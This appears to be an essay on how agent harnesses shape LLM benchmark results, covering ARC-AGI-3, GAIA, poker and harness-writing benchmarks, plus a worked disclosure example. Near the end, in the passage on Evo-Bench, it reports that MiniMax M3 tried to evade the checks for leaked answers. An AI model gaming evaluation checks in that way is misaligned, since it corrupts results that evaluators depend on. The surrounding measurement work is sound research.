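In the results from Yao and colleagues, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. The pattern was weaker for work that was completely correct. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and little variation, but its share of perfect results differed by 9 points between harnesses.

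They also used one set of tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then compared those choices on other tasks with a single harness for all models. Choosing per model raised the share of perfect results by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the average score. The apparent interactions between model and harness in the average scores may therefore be mostly noise, apart from extreme cases like Qwen in Goose, which a good shared harness also avoids.

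Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on the harness. GAIA's questions for a general assistant often require searching the web or reading files. Starace gave five models 139 questions in three harnesses, with three attempts each. The first harness was ReAct, the second had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting.

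The prediction failed on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with three roles. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points. A test for interaction rejected the hypothesis that all five models gained equally (p < 0.0001).

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web tool, which mainly affected the two more structured harnesses. Counting these attempts as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both of those harnesses, so the tools might explain much of its improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a cleaner comparison. With the same tools, it scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with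 three roles.

### When a model can do every step

A model's own skill can also be necessary but not sufficient. In *Lost in Aggregation*, GPT-4o rarely solved a maze alone, but it usually did when software handled movement along the corridors and left only the choices at junctions to the model. A theoretical result from October 2026 helps explain why such a simple harness can make so much difference.

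Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, consider whether one place on a map of one-way streets can be reached from another. The model only has to answer whether a street runs directly from A to B, which it can look up. The harness runs a breadth-first search. It keeps a list of places reached so far, queries the model for the streets that lead out of each, and adds the new places until it reaches the destination or has no new places to add.

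Without the harness, the model has to solve the street problem from the whole map. Language models are built on transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. If a transformer writes only a short chain of reasoning, whose length grows with the logarithm of the map's size, then under standard assumptions about its numerical precision it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates count their inputs. The street problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that need very little memory if the solver can guess the right path. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If so, a transformer limited to such short reasoning can't solve the street problem on every map, however much it trains on records of the harness's searches.

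Gai and colleagues observed similar gaps in practice. On nested brackets and a box-pushing puzzle, they trained small models to imitate a model of the same size working inside a harness. These imitators never matched its performance, but larger ones did. A longer chain of reasoning also closed the gap on an arithmetic task. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a harness that called it 85 times, and about 36% after training to do the same work in one pass. A 4-billion-parameter model closed that gap.

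So even when a model performs every step, it may not deserve credit for the whole result, because the harness may have supplied the search that turned those steps into a solution. In that case the interaction between model and harness is positive, the reverse of GPT-5.5 and the poker rules. But the proof concerns the hardest maps as they grow without limit, and it doesn't cover models that write long chains of reasoning. A strong model that can reason at length may be able to run the same search itself.

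### Removing a fact

Two less demanding tests can show what a model does with one particular piece of help. The simpler one removes a fact and leaves everything else alone, as Yi and colleagues did when they hid buried ore from Minecraft agents. Changing only one thing can be difficult. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* notes that extra guidance, more computation, limits on actions and chances to repair mistakes can all affect an agent's success. If removing a route also shortens the prompt or gives the model fewer calls, the test measures the effects of those changes too.

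Removing one item at a time can also miss help that the harness supplies twice. If a poker prompt includes an opponent's statistics and a note calling the same opponent a "calling station", deleting only one of them may not change the result, even if deleting both would.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five harness parts around a small model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, tools had a Shapley share of 17.7 percentage points and planning had −2.9. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the harness with all five parts scored 24%, barely more than the 22% with tools alone, while tools with two kinds of prompted reasoning scored 43%. With only 100 questions, the margins of error are wide.

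The shares for GSM8K add up to exactly 24 points. Since Shapley shares always add up to the total gain, the score with no parts must have been zero. That is surprisingly low for school maths, even for a small model. The model may not have had a fair chance to answer in the bare condition, which would exaggerate the value of the tools.

Task success may also be the wrong measure for some parts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) attributes a low share of task success to a module that made the model reflect on its mistakes, but suggests that success rates may not capture how well a model reflects.

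### Supplying a false fact

The other test gives the model a false fact and checks whether the model acts on it. Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and an opponent bets $100. Calling costs $100 and makes the final pot $300, so the model needs to win about 33% of the time to break even. With a 25% chance of winning, it should fold. The harness then prints "pot odds: 20%", which makes calling look profitable. The model can detect the error by calculating the odds from the pot and the bet.

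A researcher could replay many such hands with the correct figure, with no figure and with the false one. The effect of the false figure is

F = P(call | false figure) − P(call | no figure)

If the model calls in 10% of hands with no figure and 70% with the false one, F is 60 percentage points. The "no figure" condition is needed because a model that plays badly might have called anyway.

The two tests are more useful together. Starting from the score with the correct fact:

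| Score without the fact | Score with a false fact | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | The model ignores the fact or checks it |
| Same | Lower | The model could do the work but trusts the harness instead |
| Lower | About the same as without the fact | The model notices the error but can't work out the right value |
| Lower | Lower still | The model depends on the harness for this part of the task |

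A removal test alone would miss the second case. The score wouldn't change, so the model would appear to have done the work itself, when in the normal runs it was following the harness.

The model must be able to check the false fact. If a Minecraft harness falsely reports ore buried in rock, a model that digs there has made no mistake, and the test shows only that it used the information. The errors should also be rare and plausible, because a model given several absurd claims may stop relying on the harness altogether. Existing harnesses sometimes contain suitable errors by accident. The published example from the Diplomacy harness lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, so researchers could check whether models send armies there to capture it.

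The closest published experiment seems to be by Ríos-García and colleagues. They inserted steps from earlier runs, both successful and failed, into the model's history as if the model had already taken them. In routine work such as building a machine-learning predictor, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results, and steps from failed runs did little harm. In harder problems, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, steps from a successful run helped only when they included almost the entire solution.

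That last result is what we'd expect if the inserted steps were supplying the answer. But a failed run can contain accurate measurements along with poor decisions, so a model that recovers from one may have used those measurements. Changing a single measurement in a successful run to a false value would show more directly whether the model checks what it is given.

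## What benchmark designers can fix, remove or disclose

Removing or falsifying a fact can show how a model uses a finished harness. Benchmark designers have to decide much earlier which harness to use and whether to give every model the same one. Each common policy suits a different claim.

### One harness for every model

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can be compared fairly only if they all use the same harness. It compares this harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers keep the air conditions constant so that only the wing differs. The proposed framework would fix how the harness calls the model, stores the history, runs tools and reads replies. It would also freeze the environment, so that a web page couldn't change between runs. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools.

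Small details of a harness can affect a model's score. If a model leaves a stray comma in a tool request, a strict harness counts a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues. A leaderboard that mixes results from both kinds of harness partly reflects differences between the harnesses.

The same harness can suit some models better than others, as PI suited GPT-6 Astra better than Claude Opus 5. Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as standards because a rival's model would have to run in software built for another model. But a neutral harness can also favour one model by accident.

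Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source harness, and suggest that scores from other harnesses would be directly comparable if those harnesses called models, ran tools and stored memory in the same way. That seems too optimistic, because PI's problems with Claude may have come from something as minor as a missing time limit. Running every model in two or three standard harnesses and publishing all the scores would be safer. They also propose numbering each version of the standard and not comparing scores across versions, which would let designers fix such problems later.

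### ARC-AGI-3 and the minimal harness

Designers can also remove as much help as possible, as some Pokémon developers did with their maps and pathfinders. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a model in a minimal harness is given positions from an undisclosed game as text and tries to find the best move. The text format prevents poor vision from lowering the score, and the secrecy makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test.

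With a minimal harness, the model has to handle nearly everything itself, including reading images, formatting replies and keeping notes. A model that is bad at any of these may fail a test of strategy for reasons that have little to do with strategy. This problem arose in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal as well as the rules. The score for each completed level is

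S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

The foundation's original policy was to use no harness for official scores. Software still had to pass messages back and forth, but it gave models no tools and only a short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation wanted to measure the intelligence of the models, not of the people who design harnesses. To show how much those people could contribute, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This harness-only baseline shows that a perfect score on the public games needn't involve a model, so official scores come from private games.

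The foundation also had evidence that harnesses tuned to a few games don't work reliably on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that reading the grid wasn't what limited the models. That doesn't quite follow, because the Duke harness lets the model run Python, and the model may have used code to read some of the grid.

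No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and output tokens fell to a sixth of their previous number.

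Neither change gave the model any information about the games. The original score therefore partly measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol performed after losing its earlier reasoning, which most people would not consider part of puzzle-solving.

ARC Prize now allows two harnesses and labels every score with the one used. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for retaining reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice matters on the private games used for official scores:

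| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The labels haven't prevented bad comparisons. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

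TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit, though. The Provider Adapter contains no maps, rules or solutions, and it couldn't play without a model. Astra worked out the games in both conditions, and the adapter let it keep what it had learned. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores is a good reason to report the harness, but not to credit it with solving the puzzles.

Reporting both scores seems right to me. The Standard score compares models under the same conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory its provider designed for it. ARC Prize also publishes its code and replays of the games, and keeps extra tools off unless the settings list them. But it uses a single run per setting, so it's hard to interpret Astra scoring twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The testing policy also caps a run at $10,000, although every Astra run in the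 results cost more than $17,000.

### The best harness for each model

A third policy is to give each model the harness that suits it best. OpenAI recommends a mild version of this, which is to test models with the settings that its products use. The policy makes sense if the claim is about what a model can do, because a model may fail at a task in a poor harness even if it has the ability.

Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or making changes until the test score rises. Some of that rise can be luck. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses will, on average, score about 2.3 points above its true level, so a developer who tries ten harnesses will tend to outscore one who tries two.

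Designers can limit this by letting developers tune on one set of tasks and scoring them on another. They should also give every developer the same tuning budget and publish the number of versions tried. These steps don't make the harness generic, however, because a coding harness tuned on old bugs may do well on new bugs and still be useless for anything else.

ARC Prize puts most specialised harnesses on a separate board, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from public games. The foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness" scored 95.3% there, while OpenClaw, a general harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2%. That gap is not evidence of a difference between models.

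### Scoring the product

The fourth policy treats the model and harness as one product. Zhu and colleagues accept this for products such as Claude Code, as long as nobody presents the result as the model's score. ARC Prize's competition also rewards whole systems. Tufa Labs won first place in its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

A buyer may not need to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness until they want to switch to a cheaper model or the vendor updates the harness. The old score can't predict the result of either change. A product score should at least come with a version number and a date.

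### Poker bots written by models

Some benchmarks have the model build its own help. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker bots and improve them in five stages. The bots then played in a tournament at six-player tables, where Claude 4 Sonnet's bots did best. The top models' bots tended to play balanced or aggressive poker, and the weaker models' bots tended to play more defensively.

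The models write bots and make no decisions during the games, so the harness can't give them an opponent's statistics or a list of good bets mid-game. It can help them only while they are writing the bots. According to *huskyholdem bench*, the project's documentation, models start from a template with fixed functions, one of which must return the bot's next action. They also get feedback on how their bots perform. The template passes the bot its cards and the state of the game, but contains no strategy.

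This design makes luck easier to deal with. Confirming a lead as small as o3's on PokerBattle takes a huge number of hands, and a finished bot can play them with far less compute than a language model that makes every decision. However, playing more hands can't show whether the same model would write an equally good bot next time. Testing that requires the model to write several bots, and Kumar and colleagues averaged over several trials.

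The score also combines poker skill with programming skill. A model with an excellent strategy may write one bad bug and lose to a model with a dull strategy and working code. A very simple human-written bot that plays only strong hands would be a useful baseline. If a model's bot lost to it, the model would have added little through either skill.

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran a longer contest of this kind in six games, including poker. Pairs of models competed over 15 rounds and could revise their bots before each one. The researchers chose mini-SWE-agent as the harness because developers often optimise more elaborate ones for particular models and benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but fourth in poker, where its rating was 1248 and GPT-5's was 1599. On that scale, GPT-5 should win about 88% of poker tournaments between the two.

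The starter code came with example bots and recommended strategies, but the models had to find them for themselves. A bot built on these examples or strategies is partly the work of whoever wrote them. Entering the example bots unchanged would give a harness-only baseline.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving models their opponent's code in one of the other games. GPT-5 opened it in 12.8% of rounds, yet its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. Designers should therefore record both whether the harness offered an item and whether the model used it.

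### Harnesses written by models

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can improve a harness for another model. The starting harness had little more than a command line. The model under test could study results on 160 practice tasks, rewrite the harness and try again up to 20 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then used the final version on 448 new tasks. Because DeepSeek did the tasks every time, differences in the scores should come from the harnesses.

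| Harness written by | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (starting version) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human experts | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The overall score gives search and office work twice the weight of general tasks. Search therefore accounts for 13.1 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol added, or nearly 80%. The starting harness had no dedicated search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol built tools for searching the web and reading pages. Those tools are useful engineering, but a missing search tool is an easy fault to spot. Adding a standard search tool to the starting harness would show how much the models contributed beyond fixing that fault.

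Huang and colleagues call it a milestone that models beat the human-built harness on general tasks. But the scores, 59.4% and 56.3%, come from a single run on only 64 tasks, so the difference is two tasks, 38 against 36. The half-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is also too small to mean much, since three runs of an identical harness on the practice tasks differed by up to 2.2 points.

The choice of tasks may favour some of the contestants. Huang and colleagues looked for tasks where a better harness leads to a better score, using 12 harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three also competed and took the top three places. They may have been the best contestants, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that respond to the kinds of changes they make. Selecting tasks with harnesses written by models outside the competition would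 remove this doubt.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between the models that write harness updates. Seven models wrote updates for the same three agents, and the average gains from the best and worst of the seven differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to filter some data. Instructions written by Qwen3.5-9B, a very small model, fixed this as well as instructions written by Opus.

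The two results are compatible because the models working on the harness had different tasks. In Lin and colleagues' experiment they mostly wrote instructions, while in Evo-Bench they could rewrite the whole program and had to build missing tools. But useful help clearly doesn't have to come from a strong model.

### When a tool counts as the model's own

GPT-6 Astra also played ARC-AGI-3 in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers could not run code.

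Astra still deserves most of the credit because it wrote its own maze solver, especially as it had to work out the rules of the game first. The result is good evidence that Astra can solve an unfamiliar game by writing and running code, but weaker evidence that it could search the maze without running code.

If the researchers saved Astra's route finder and gave it to a smaller model, the route finder would become part of that model's harness. The smaller model would deserve no more credit for the routes than if a person had written the code. The same applies to Astra if it starts a new test with tools from an earlier one, unless the benchmark is meant to measure learning over time.

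Where the model gets its solution also matters. A poker bot copied from the starter code isn't much of an achievement, and a harness with the practice answers written into it would be worse. Evo-Bench guards against this by scoring on new tasks, withholding the practice answers from DeepSeek and checking for leaked answers. The checks showed that MiniMax M3 had tried to evade them, and Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero.

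### A disclosure for a trading game

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls for disclosure in its title, but a list of software components wouldn't tell most readers what the model did. A better disclosure starts with the claim. Imagine a game called Salt Road, in which merchants carry goods between ports for 30 days. Its designers announce that Model A earned 680 coins, and claim that it "can plan profitable routes and anticipate its rivals". They then list everything the harness supplies:

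| What Model A receives | Who computed it | Kind of help | What the designers do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, prices, its cargo, rivals' trades so far | The game | Raw observation | Keep it as text |
| Average price of each good | Harness, from prices in the prompt | Derived fact | Keep and disclose |
| Profit from every possible trip | Harness, from prices and distances in the prompt | Derived fact | Remove, because it does much of the planning |
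| "Rival B usually buys salt" | Harness, from old games not in the prompt | Record-keeping and arithmetic | Remove, because anticipating rivals is part of the claim |
| The port that tomorrow's storm will close | Harness, from the game's memory | Privileged information | Remove |
| "Keep 100 coins in reserve" | The designers | Strategic advice | Remove |
| A menu of only the five best trips | Harness | Action filter | Remove |
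| Notes from earlier days | Model A | Memory | Fix the maximum length |
| Another try after an illegal order | Harness, from the rules | Checking | Fix the limit at two |

Next, they run the baselines. Each average below comes from 400 games and has a standard error of 15 coins.

| Run | Average coins |
| --- | --- |
| Random legal trades, no special help | 100 |
| Model A with only the rules and raw state | 420 |
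| A program that takes the first trip on the menu | 610 |
| Model A with the original harness | 680 |
| Model A with the revised harness | 450 |
| The same, with rivals' past trades hidden | 445 |

In the original harness, Model A earned 680 coins, only 70 more (standard error 21) than a program that can't plan. Model A probably added something, but most of those coins required no planning. The 450 coins it earned in the revised harness are much better evidence of planning, because random trades earn 100. Hiding the rivals' trades hardly changed the result, so the designers have no evidence that Model A anticipates its rivals, and they drop that part of the claim.

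The published result could then read: "Model A earned 450 coins on average in 400 new games, compared with 100 for random trades. It planned its own routes from a text description of the market. The harness (version 2) averaged past prices, stored the model's notes and allowed two retries after an illegal order. We tried three versions of the harness on 50 separate practice games. We found no sign that the model used its rivals' past trades."
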